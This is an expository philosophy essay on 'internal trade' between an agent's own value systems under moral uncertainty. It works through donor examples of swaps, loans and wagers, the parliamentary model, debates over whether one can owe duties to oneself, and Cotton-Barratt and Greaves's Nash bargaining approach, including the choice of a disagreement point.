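# Trades between an agent's own value systems, and the decision theory that should govern them

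## What it means to trade with yourself

An internal trade is a deal between value systems within a single agent, which can be a person, an organisation or an artificial system. A value system is any ranking of outcomes or acts to which the agent gives some weight, such as a moral theory, a worldview or a lasting interest. Philosophers have come to the idea mostly by asking how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. People with different values often benefit from bargaining with each other, and an agent with several value systems might also benefit from acting as if those systems had bargained. Writers on the subject therefore imagine a representative for each value system. The word "part" refers to such a representative and does not imply a separate mind.

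Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with 60% credence (degree of belief) in a moral theory that favours global health charities and 40% credence in one that favours charities for future generations. The theories disagree only about which charity should get her money. Many people would tell her to split it 60/40, which Lloyd calls Proportionality. If she gives $10,000 a year, the part of her that favours global health directs $6,000 and the part that favours future generations directs $4,000. Both parts could do better than that, as some made-up figures show.

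In a swap, a part concedes one issue in exchange for getting its way on another. The health part would most like to buy bed nets. By its standard, a network of clinics does 95% as much good per dollar. The clinics also test patients for new diseases that might become pandemics, so the future part values each dollar given to them as much as 20 cents given to its own favourite charity. The health part agrees to fund the clinics instead of the nets, and the future part gives it $600 in return.

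In a loan, one part gives up resources now in return for resources later. Suppose a measles outbreak makes each dollar spent on health do one and a half times as much good this year as next, while the future part's favourite research institute can use money equally well in either year. The future part lends its whole $4,000, and the health part repays $5,000 out of next year's donation.

In a wager, a part gives up resources in one possible state of the world in exchange for resources in another. A study due in the spring will show whether a new method of preventing pandemics works, and the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If the method works, the future part's dollars will do three times as much good as they would if it failed. The health part's dollars do the same good either way. Before the study comes out, the parts agree that the health part will give the future part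 $3,000 if the method works, and the future part will give the health part all of its $4,000 if the method fails.

| Deal | Health part, no deal | Health part, with deal | Future part, no deal | Future part, with deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 6,000 | 6,270 | 4,000 | 4,720 |
| Loan (two years together) | 15,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Wager (expected value) | 6,000 | 6,500 | 8,000 | 10,500 |

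Each figure measures good by one part's own standard, where one unit is the good done by an ordinary dollar to that part's favourite charity. We can therefore see that both parts gain without comparing the health columns with the future columns.

Each deal is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one part prefers it to no deal and no part considers it worse. The outcome without a deal is called the disagreement point, which here is the 60/40 split.

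Both parts gain from the wager ex ante, before anyone knows the result of the study. Ex post, one of them has lost, because either the health part has $3,000 instead of $6,000 or the future part has nothing. The parts bet because the result matters more to one of them than to the other. They agree about the odds, since they share the donor's beliefs about the facts. Lloyd stipulates that neither theory is risk loving, so a sure donation is at least as good as a lottery with the same expected donation. The health part still takes the bet because its expected donation rises by $500, but it would decline if it were sufficiently cautious.

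### Moral uncertainty and the rules that do without bargaining

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces a problem like the donor's with the case of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all of this, so her uncertainty is moral rather than factual. She does not know what she ought to do because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

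The same book uses "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. Some theories only rank options. Others also give the gaps between options meaningful relative sizes, so the step from A to B can be twice the step from B to C, even though the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. A part that can rank whole packages can already judge a swap, but to judge a wager it also needs the relative sizes of the gaps, because it has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

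MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord do not favour bargaining. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness: take each option's choiceworthiness on every theory, average those numbers using the agent's credences as weights, and choose the option with the highest average. They argue that people handle uncertainty about facts in just this way, and that it would be arbitrary to switch methods when the uncertain proposition happens to be a moral one. Applied to the donor, the rule turns on a ratio. If a dollar for future generations matters more than 1.5 times as much on the future theory as a health dollar does on the health theory, all $10,000 goes to future generations. Below that ratio it all goes to health. (This assumes that the ten-thousandth dollar does as much good as the first, and that neither theory sees value in the other's charity.)

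Under the other standard rule, My Favourite Theory, the agent follows whichever theory she has the highest credence in. The donor then gives everything to health.

Neither rule recommends the split, then, except by accident. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a similar case, in which one theory ranks existential risks to humanity far above poverty. He argues that maximising expected choiceworthiness would send the whole budget to existential risk even if the agent had only 1% credence in that theory. Yet Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional division, without support from any earlier account of moral uncertainty. That doesn't prove the philanthropists right, but it is a reason to look for a rule that would make sense of what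 they do.

Both rules have other problems. To average across theories, an agent must put them on a common scale, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that or whether it is possible. Averaging also gives great influence to any theory with enormous stakes. Plant imagines a charity that reliably saves souls from eternal damnation. Under the averaging rule, someone with almost no credence in the religion behind it would still have to fund it ahead of malaria prevention.

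My Favourite Theory avoids both problems, but its recommendations depend on how finely you count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe an agent with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. The rule tells the agent to follow egoism, because each utilitarian variant has only 9%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Johan Gustafsson, one of the rule's main defenders, argued for a version of it in 2014 but recanted in 2022. His reason was that it can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory the agent takes seriously, than some available alternative. An agent who follows that recommendation misses a Pareto improvement that trade between its parts should find.

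### From trade between people to a parliament in the head

The model for such deals is trade between people. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they consider much more important. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The definition excludes, for example, two charity directors who exchange a car for a website redesign because they need different things.

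Even opponents can trade in this way. In another of Ord's cases, one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and another plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they both do better if they send the money to Oxfam, which both think is a good charity.

Ord treats trade within one person as an edge case. In his example, Alex wants to fly from Boston to Paris but stays at home because he worries about carbon emissions. A friend suggests that he fly and pay to offset twice the carbon. Alex gets his holiday at a small extra cost and the climate benefits, so the new plan is better than staying at home by both his self-interest and his moral view. Ord does not formally include such cases in his definition, though he thinks some of his analysis applies to them.

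Trade between people starts from a default, which is what each person would do without the deal. This may not carry over easily to trade within one agent, and Ord remarks that moral uncertainty has no analogue of it. The donor has a default only because her money is easy to divide and a 60/40 split seems natural. An agent who must pick a single dinner or career has no such obvious starting point, so it is unclear what counts as a gain.

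The parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Ord, gives the parts a setting in which to bargain. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), a blog post, sketches a version in which you imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51% of the delegates would never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes always wins. This gives other delegates a reason to bargain for a small party's votes. Bostrom suggests that a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on existential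 risk and otherwise live completely selfishly.

Newberry and Ord apply the model to Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare and so favours the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a version that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a version that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she should order the pie. In the parliament, sixty of the hundred delegates have reason to bargain votes away from the pie, and ten of those also have reason to bargain votes away from the linguine with clams. No delegate strongly objects to the lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on it. They expect that maximising expected choiceworthiness would also pick the curry, so the case is stronger evidence against My Favourite Theory than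 for bargaining.

The trades available to the parliament depend on how many decisions it considers at once. Newberry and Ord point out that if it treats each decision separately, a theory's delegates cannot concede something minor today in return for something important later, even when every theory would rank that combination best. If the parliament settles a whole life's decisions at once, it can find all such deals, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

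Plant gives an everyday example of a concession with a later return. You want to eat factory-farmed meat, and you have 60% credence in a view that permits it and 40% in a view on which it is seriously wrong. The parts of you that represent these views might agree that you eat the salad, provided that you later do more charity work than you otherwise would have. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) likewise models the agent's decision as a bargain among internal parts committed to different moral theories, using the economic theory of bargaining.

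### What a deal needs in order to work

Trading with yourself raises three questions. The first is whether the parts can be parties to a deal when a single agent stands on both sides and could rewrite the terms at any moment. The second is what terms they would reach if they can. In the donor's swap, both parts would gain from any payment between about $316 and $1,500, and nothing so far singles out $600. The most common proposal, the Nash bargaining solution, is the deal that maximises the product of the parts' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that part's weight. The third question is why the agent should keep to the terms once the parts have settled on them.

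That last problem does not arise for every deal. The donor can carry out the swap with a single online form, sending $6,600 to the clinics and $3,400 to the future part's charity. Neither part then owes the other anything, so she needs a reason to accept the deal but no further reason to honour it later.

The loan is different because, when repayment falls due, the outbreak is over and the health part has already spent the money. The donor has a new $10,000 and still has 60% credence in the health theory, yet the deal requires her to give $9,000 to future generations. If she decides afresh each year, she will probably go back to splitting the money 60/40. If the part that values future generations had foreseen this, it would not have lent the money.

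People who trade with each other have ways around the problem. Ord mentions checking receipts, putting money in escrow, and expecting to trade again. He also warns that if nothing enforces a deal and no reputation is at stake, it would be wrong under most forms of consequentialism for the consequentialist to carry out their side. An agent who trades with herself has no outside party to hold the escrow unless she arranges for one. But she may well expect further rounds of trade, which give the health part some reason to repay, since it might want to borrow again.

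Suppose the study in the wager shows that the method has failed. The future part now owes its whole $4,000 and will get nothing in return, because the health part would have paid only if the method had worked. If the donor never expects to make another such bet, the only reason left to pay is that both parts would have accepted the deal before the result came in. A puzzle about the size of the universe has the same structure, with far larger stakes.

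## Whether parts of one agent can be parties to a deal

When the donor's loan falls due, her health part owes $5,000 to her future part. A debt needs a creditor, so whether this is a real debt depends on what the parts are. They could be rival moral theories, values she holds at the same time, or interests that guide her decisions at different times.

### What the parts might be

In work on moral uncertainty, the parts usually stand for rival theories, of which at most one is true. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves treat the theories themselves as the players. Such a part has only the agent's credence in its theory, plus any money or influence that a rule attaches to that credence, and it can lose both if the agent comes across a good counterargument. It has no welfare, so when the donor neglects future generations, the outcome ranks lower by one theory's standard, but the theory is no worse off.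 Only the donor can act for the part, by working out what a delegate for that theory would accept.

A person can also face a conflict between her values without being unsure of anything. She may value both her work as a philosopher and her life as a parent, and think neither is a mistake. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls such roles practical identities, which are descriptions under which a person values herself. On reflection, the person endorses each value's claim on her time and money. If she misses her daughter's childhood to finish a book, she has lost something she values, however good the book is. When she acts in either role, she acts for the value that goes with it.

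Interests can also take turns. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, imagines someone who would rather play video games today than work on a paper, and who will regret it two months from now after missing a deadline. While an interest is dominant, it has the use of the person's body, time and bank account. It can lose a lot, because earlier interests may have spent the money and later ones can undo its work. Somebody really does act for it, namely the person as she is at that time, although its rival is never in charge at the same moment. (The psychiatrist George Ainslie based a theory of willpower on successive interests of this kind.)

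In an organisation, the parts might be departments with their own staff and budgets, and these can bargain in the ordinary sense. A single person is a harder case. The same 60/40 division of the donor's money could reflect doubt about which theory is right, unequal devotion to two causes, or a habit of caring about malaria in spring and pandemics in autumn. A formula for dividing the money might treat all three cases alike, but an objection to counting one kind of part as a party to a deal may not apply to another.

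### Only one agent acts

Literal bargaining needs two parties who can make offers, refuse them and walk away. If their talks fail, something happens next that an observer could discover, but when the donor's parts fail to agree, nothing happens until the donor acts. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves accept this. They describe a conflict between internal parts in which only the whole agent can act, and they call talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical".

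Korsgaard offers the strongest argument against treating the parts as separate agents. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she imagines that the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do, and that each sends its own orders to your limbs. Neither half gets anything done until they agree. On this view, you are one agent because you have to act and have only one body to act with. Korsgaard adds that when you deliberate, you think of yourself as something over and above your desires that chooses which one to act on, rather than waiting to see which one wins. She thinks the same need for unity applies across time, because careers and friendships take years. That counts against treating next month's interest as a separate agent, too.

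Korsgaard's argument allows for conflict between the donor's two sides, and even for a settlement. But whatever procedure the donor uses to reach a settlement, she herself adopts it and is responsible for the result. A part of her that could hold her to a deal against her considered judgement would have to be a second agent, and Korsgaard denies that there is one.

Defenders of internal trade can reply that the parts don't need to be literal parties. They can test the donor's choice by asking what the parts would agree to if they could bargain. This test works well for efficiency. Funding clinics instead of bed nets gives each part more of what it values, so if she turns down that swap, she serves both of her concerns worse than she could have. That criticism holds even though nobody made or accepted an offer.

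Fairness is harder to establish than mutual benefit. Many different payments would have left both parts better off, so calling one of them fair requires a view about what each part should get. A bargaining formula supplies one, but only after somebody has specified what happens without a deal. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves propose choosing this no-deal outcome so that the resulting theory is satisfactory. That is a sensible way to build a rule, but it means that the imagined bargain isn't independent evidence that the rule's advice is good.

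A hypothetical contract also lacks the force of a real one, as Ronald Dworkin argued against John Rawls's theory of justice in 1973. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed to that price on Monday. Similarly, even if the donor's parts would have agreed to a loan last year, that alone doesn't show that she must repay it now. But she actually decided to make the loan, and she may have promised herself that she would see it through.

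### Releasing yourself from your own promise

In 1959, the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can owe anything to themselves. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, quotes his three premises, which in plain words are:

- Anyone who is owed a duty holds a right against the person who owes it.
- Anyone who holds such a right can waive it, which frees the other person from the duty.
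- Nobody can release themselves from an obligation.

If the same person owes a duty and is owed it, the first two premises imply that she can release herself, which the last one rules out. Singer therefore thought there could be no such duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, he held that a promise to oneself can only express a settled determination to act. Hobbes had argued similarly that a sovereign was never bound by the law, because he can repeal any law that troubles him.

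Connie Rosati rejects that last step. If you promise me something, I can release you whenever I like, but the promise binds you until I do. She thinks the same is true of a promise you make to yourself. Muñoz extends her point to all duties to oneself and argues that Hobbes's principle isn't a truth of logic. You may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bicycle, and ride it to work if she agrees, but that doesn't mean you may ride it before asking. Similarly, being able to release yourself from a duty doesn't mean you are already released.

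This makes the donor's debt coherent, but it gives the lender little assurance of repayment. Muñoz thinks that a duty you can easily escape gives you no reason to comply. Suppose you have promised a friend a lift from the airport, and you know they would gladly let you off if you rang. You still owe them the lift. Muñoz says that the promise gives you a reason not to leave them stranded without ringing, but no reason to prefer driving there to ringing. He relies on the principle, which he calls Stability, that a reason to do something can't depend for its force on your doing it. If he is right, a donor who can cancel the repayment at will has a reason not to default while the debt stands, but no reason to refrain from cancelling it.

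Schaab thinks this concedes too much, because we blame people for failing in their duties, and blame makes sense only if they had good enough reason to comply. In his example, Francis destroys his best painting because his brother has mocked it, and then blames himself. If choosing to destroy the painting also cancelled his duty to spare it, it is hard to see what he could blame himself for. Schaab also denies that the airport promise fails the Stability test, because the duty lapses if you ring and your friend lets you off, but not merely because you fail to turn up.

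For internal trade, the most important part of Schaab's account is who can grant a release. A person may owe it to himself as a philosopher to work on his paper. As a gamer, he would like to be let off, but a wish to play video games isn't a motive he has from his perspective as a philosopher, so it can't support a release from that perspective. Paul Schofield, who also defends duties to oneself, had compared such a waivable duty to handcuffs whose wearer holds the keys. Schaab replies that release is often much harder than turning a key, and that an attempt can fail.

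Schaab supports the account with a chain of imaginary cases. In the first, your later self can legitimately demand that you work today, and only that later self can waive the demand. Schofield agrees that this duty binds you. In the second, the later self can travel back in time and release you in person. The duty still binds you, because other people's claims bind you even though they can release you in person. In the third, the later self grants the release by telepathy. In the last, Schaab replaces the later self with your present self as a philosopher. The release is still a mental act that has to come from one particular perspective, so he thinks the duty binds you in this case if it did in the first. A sceptic will probably object to this last step, since only here could the person who wants the release also grant it at that moment.

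If Schaab is right, the donor's future part can block the release. She can't cancel the $5,000 repayment just because she would now like to spend it on clinics, since that motive belongs to the part that owes the money. The cancellation would have to make sense to someone who cares about future generations. Such a person might agree if the research institute had closed and no comparable project could use the money.

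However, opposed interests alone don't give a part a veto. A runner's craving for cigarettes conflicts with her interest in healthy lungs, but that doesn't give it a veto over her quitting. Schaab requires that a demand be justifiable from a moral standpoint that all moral agents share, where a person's perspectives "negotiate their demands". So the future part can block the release only if its claim on the money was already legitimate, and the 60/40 division doesn't establish that. The donor, who has a stake in the answer, is also the only judge of whether a release came from the right perspective.

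Schaab describes an alternative view from Yuliya Kanygina, that a person releases herself from a duty only if she endorses the release on reflection. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado hasn't released himself from his duty not to risk his health, but a leading scientist who does so after weighing the risk against a possible breakthrough has. On this view, a donor who skips the repayment on a whim still owes it, while one who stands by her decision after careful thought does not. That protects the loan against temptation but not against a considered change of plan, and the donor could easily still want to default after reflecting.

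Muñoz would object that a debt between parts isn't really a duty to oneself, and he calls defending only duties between parts a pyrrhic victory. But a debt between parts is exactly what someone needs to explain internal loans.

### Paying a theory that may be false

Suppose the donor's parts are rival theories. If the one that favours future generations is false, it is hard to see why she should repay it. Defaulting would let no one down, and the money would go to something that matters less than the theory implies.

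The natural reply is that she doesn't know which theory is false. By her own estimate, there is a 40% chance that future generations have the moral importance this theory gives them, and she should take that seriously. This is a good reply, but it doesn't mean she owes the theory anything. Her reason regards future people, much as, in Muñoz's example, promising a friend to water their petunias gives you a duty to your friend that merely regards the plants.

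The chance that the theory is true gives the donor a reason to spend something on future generations every year, but the ordinary 60/40 split already does this by giving them $4,000. Repaying the loan takes another $5,000. If her credences haven't changed, the theory is no more likely to be true in the year of repayment than it was in the year of the loan, so the extra $5,000 needs a different justification.

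She could find a reason to pay now by applying the 60/40 split to both years together. Future generations should then get $8,000 of the $20,000, and since they got nothing in the first year, they should get all $8,000 in the second. That supports repaying the $4,000 that the health part borrowed, but not the extra $1,000 that made the loan worthwhile for the lender. It also depends on counting over two years rather than one, which neither theory settles. The reason to pay now comes from a rule about dividing money, which would apply even if the parts had never made a deal.

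This objection does not apply to joint values. For example, a philosopher who is also a parent does not expect to discover that one of these commitments was an error.

### Theories that refuse to trade

Some moral views forbid certain acts regardless of the benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that giving away or selling a tooth for transplant was a way of partially murdering oneself. A part of an agent that represented this view would refuse to sell a tooth even if the money would buy a thousand bed nets.

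The standard model of bargaining does not allow for such a part. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves assume that every theory obeys the axioms of expected utility, so a large enough chance of a gain can outweigh a small enough chance of something terrible. In their example, Jenny can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Half her credence is in a utilitarian theory. The other half is in a common-sense theory, on which killing is much worse than letting two die and giving to the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. In the common-sense theory's scoring, killing loses 19 points and giving the money to extinction risk loses one. By that scoring, it would be better to accept a 5% chance of killing someone if that were the only way to send the money to the homeless, because 5% of 19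 is less than one.

Someone who thinks killing is absolutely forbidden would not accept any such gamble. Even if you raised the 19 to a million, the theory would still allow a smaller chance of killing. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves acknowledge that some theories break the axioms, for instance by ranking options only by their worst possible outcome, and say they don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to fit them. They note that maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

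A part with an absolute prohibition can still trade on other matters. In Jenny's case, it would let the $1 million go to reducing extinction risk in return for a guarantee that she won't kill anyone. The utilitarian part would accept, because by its standard the donation matters much more than the killing. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves's rule also selects this package. The part with the prohibition would refuse any offer to allow a killing, but would readily make concessions to prevent one. This weakens its bargaining position, since another part could demand everything else it has.

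The main difficulty arises when the forbidden act is the only thing to be decided. If Jenny considers the killing separately from the donation, the Nash bargaining solution is to flip a fair coin. That leaves a 50% chance of killing, which is a strange way to accommodate a view on which killing is never allowed. Raising the stakes for the common-sense theory doesn't change the result, because the solution doesn't depend on the units in which a theory measures value.

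You could instead let a theory's prohibition rule out the forbidden act altogether. But then an agent with 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying could never lie, even to save a life. That would give the theory the kind of outsized influence that makes people distrust averaging. Requiring a minimum credence for a veto would avoid this, though it would be hard to justify setting the minimum at 10% rather than 20%.

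### Which parts can hold a debt

For an agent whose parts are rival theories, bargaining is a way to make decisions. It can identify a swap that is better according to both theories, and it may offer a reasonable way to divide a budget. But neither theory is owed anything under the bargain, so if the donor defaults on the loan, she has not broken a promise to anyone, though she may have chosen badly by her own rule.

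Joint values can support an obligation if Schaab is right about who may waive it. This is compatible with Korsgaard's argument, because Schaab's view doesn't require the philosopher and the gamer, who are the same person, to be two agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* similarly remark that pinching yourself doesn't require two selves. But the obligation is only as strong as the person's own endorsement of the value behind it, so a donor who stops caring about future generations no longer has a perspective from which to demand the money.

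The interests a person has at different times can also support an obligation, but mainly one that the earlier self owes the later self. Schofield argues that you can't now waive a duty to your future self, because you don't yet have the perspective from which the demand is made. If so, a smoker's future self has a claim against the present smoker.

The claim can't be very strict. Muñoz objects that Schofield's view seems to forbid having your wisdom teeth out, since the operation harms you tomorrow and you can't consent for your future self. Schaab adds that your choice today can determine which interests you have later. Suppose working on the paper now would make you so tired of it that you stopped caring about the deadline. Then a future self who wants the paper done will exist only if you play video games instead.

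A loan also needs an obligation in the other direction, because the interest that made the loan may have faded by the time repayment is due. The closest parallel is Daniel Kading's case in which A promises B to do something after B's death. B can no longer release A, and Kading thinks A is still obligated. Muñoz doubts that this has much to do with ordinary duties to oneself, but it fits a loan from a former self quite well. But a former self's claims can conflict with those of the self who has to pay. Derek Parfit described a young socialist Russian nobleman who arranges to stop his older self from funding conservative causes. If the young man's plans can bind the older one, the older man can complain just as fairly that his younger self had no right to take the choice away.

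## Setting the terms by Nash bargaining

In the donor's swap, her health part funds clinics instead of bed nets in exchange for a payment from her future part. Both parts gain from any payment between about $316 and $1,500. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024; preprint 2019) propose a formula for choosing among such deals. If the donor would otherwise split her money 60/40, their formula sets the payment at $1,026.

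### Multiplying the gains

The players are the moral theories in which the agent has some credence. Each theory i assigns a number, uᵢ(a), to the choiceworthiness of each option a. These numbers have to reflect how the theory ranks gambles, so an option that scores 5 for certain ranks equally with a fair coin toss between options that score 0 and 10. The agent's credence in theory i is pᵢ, and dᵢ is the theory's score at the disagreement point. The agent's options include lotteries, since anyone who can do A or B can also toss a coin to choose between them.

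She first discards any option that leaves some theory below its dᵢ. From the rest, she chooses the one with the highest value of

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

with one factor for each theory. This is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The mathematician John Nash's original version has no exponents and so treats all parties equally. With credences as exponents, a theory the agent finds more plausible pulls the result further towards its favourite option.

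Suppose the donor sends f dollars to the future part's charity and the rest to the clinics. The health part's score is 0.95 × (10,000 − f), against 6,000 with no deal. The future part's score is f + 0.2 × (10,000 − f), against 4,000 with no deal. Nash bargaining chooses the f that maximizes the health part's gain to the power 0.6 times the future part's gain to the power 0.4, which is about $2,974. The health part then gains 675 and the future part 379. The payment of $1,026 lies 60% of the way from the lowest acceptable payment to the highest, because the health part has 60% of the weight.

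This calculation doesn't compare units of one theory's good with units of the other's. If the future part counted lives instead of dollars and all its numbers shrank by a factor of 5,000, the product would shrink by a factor of 5,000^0.4 for every option, and the same option would still come first. Adding a constant to a theory's scores makes no difference either, because uᵢ and dᵢ rise by the same amount. Maximising expected choiceworthiness adds scores, whereas the Nash formula multiplies them, so changing one theory's units can reverse the decision when maximising expected choiceworthiness.

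Dividing a theory into two copies also leaves the outcome unchanged. Suppose the donor's 60% credence in the health theory is split between two versions, 35% in one and 25% in the other, and the two versions agree about everything. The health part's gain now appears twice in the product, to the powers 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 0.6. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call this property clone independence. My Favourite Theory lacks it and would now send all her money to future generations, since 40% is more than 35%. The property applies only to exact copies. If one version of the health theory also gave some weight to pandemics, it would enter the product as a separate player with its own scores.

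Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, give two reasons for using the Nash solution rather than another bargaining formula. Rational players would arrive at it under several sensible procedures for making and refusing offers, and it follows from several attractive sets of axioms. The first reason carries little weight here, because the donor's parts never make each other offers. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests a further reason for agents who must settle on a compromise without communicating. Each could expect the others to think of the Nash solution. That reason doesn't apply to the donor, who doesn't have to guess anyone else's choice.

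The most disputed of Nash's axioms requires the choice to stay the same if you remove only options that weren't chosen and leave the disagreement point unchanged. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing a player's best option may lower what that player can reasonably aspire to, and that this might justify a different deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula, replaces this axiom with another. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves don't examine how that solution would handle moral uncertainty.

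### Choosing the no-deal outcome

Since nothing happens by itself when the donor's parts fail to agree, she has to choose a disagreement point. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves list three kinds of candidate:

- The worst case for each theory, meaning the lowest score it gives to any available option.
- The random dictator, a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it.
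- Something fixed from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best on non-moral grounds.

For the donor, the random dictator gives a 60% chance that all her money buys bed nets and a 40% chance that it all goes to the future part's charity. The expected scores are 6,000 and 4,000, the same as for the 60/40 split. The other candidates lead to different deals.

| No-deal outcome (health and future scores) | To clinics | To future part's charity | Health part's score | Future part's score |
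|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for each part (0 and 0) | $7,500 | $2,500 | 7,125 | 4,000 |
| Random dictator (6,000 and 4,000) | $7,026 | $2,974 | 6,675 | 4,379 |
| Standing order to bed nets (8,000 and 0) | $10,000 | $0 | 9,500 | 2,000 |

If bargaining starts from the worst case, the future part gets exactly what the 60/40 split would have given it, and the health part gets the whole benefit of switching to clinics. The result is the same if bargaining starts from doing nothing and the donor would leave her money in the bank. But suppose she has a standing order that sends $8,000 to bed nets and leaves the other $2,000 unspent. If "doing nothing" means letting that order go through, the future part would get so little without a deal that the formula sends every dollar to the clinics.

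Scoring a disagreement point is much like scoring any other action, so *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) does not regard the need for one as a significant assumption. But choosing which outcome to score is harder. Using an old standing order as the disagreement point would cost future generations almost $3,000, even though the order has no bearing on what the donor owes them.

The worst case has a problem of its own. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves imagine Abdullah, who awards grants and divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. He has three serious applications. In the scores below, the all-animals theory comes first:

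- Cash transfers to poor communities: 10 and 10.
- Leaflets promoting veganism: 20 and 0.
- Eradicating a disease that affects mostly humans but also some animals: 15 and 9.

A fourth application proposes migraine research that would inject rats with an enormous number of random chemicals. It scores −50 on the all-animals theory and 0 on the other, so neither theory would fund it. With equal credences and the worst case as the disagreement point, Abdullah should fund the disease programme if there are only three applications, but the cash transfers if there are four. The rat experiments change the result, even though nobody would carry them out, because they lower the all-animals theory's no-deal score from 10 to −50, which weakens its bargaining position.

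Cotton-Barratt and Greaves solve this by ignoring any option that another option beats on one theory without doing worse on the rest, so the worst case comes only from the options that remain. Expected choiceworthiness sometimes needs the same fix, for example when theories are put on a common scale by treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. On that scale, the rat experiments would also make Abdullah switch from the disease programme to cash transfers.

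### Deciding two things separately or together

Jenny's choices about the killing and the $1 million give her four possible packages. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves assign them these scores, with the utilitarian theory first and the common-sense theory, in which she has equal credence, second:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

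For the killing alone, with the worst case as the disagreement point, the utilitarian theory gains 1 × q and the common-sense theory gains 19 × (1 − q) if Jenny kills with probability q. The product of these gains is highest when q is one half, so Jenny should toss a fair coin. The 1 and the 19 only scale the product and don't affect which q is best. Similar reasoning applies to the donation, where the utilitarian theory has 19 points at stake and the common-sense theory has one. Jenny therefore tosses one coin for each decision, and her expected score is zero on both theories.

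When Jenny decides both questions at once, the worst contender for each theory scores −10. If she lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, each theory gains 19 points over that score, and the product is 19. Each theory's favourite package gives the other theory no gain, so its product is zero. If she kills one and supports homeless people, each theory gains one point, and the product is one. No lottery over the packages does better than 19, so Jenny should choose the (9, 9) package for certain. The random dictator, which gives both theories a no-deal score of zero, leads to the same choice.

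Jenny loses nine points in expectation on each theory by treating the questions separately. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can settle a whole life's decisions at once, and there is no privileged way to divide them up. They argue that a usable rule should therefore give much the same advice across many ways of dividing them, and the Nash formula doesn't.

A case in Greaves's slides shows the practical drawback. You are 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. If you maximised expected choiceworthiness, you would probably abstain. If you applied the Nash formula to this meal alone, you would eat meat with 90% probability. The formula never compares units between theories, so it can give a choice extra weight for being important on a theory only by comparing it with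 other choices on the same theory, and a single meal with two options provides no other choice for comparison.

A defender can reply that the grand problem sets the standard and that smaller calculations are only approximations to it. Utilitarians can't trace all the consequences of their actions either, and few people think that refutes utilitarianism. But an approximation ought to come close to its target, and Jenny's coins don't. The defender needs some advice about which decisions to group together. The obvious advice is to combine those that the theories rank differently in importance, as Jenny's do, because that is where they can trade. (Bargaining once over a policy for a whole life would remove the boundaries altogether, though it might also leave nothing to bargain about afterwards.)

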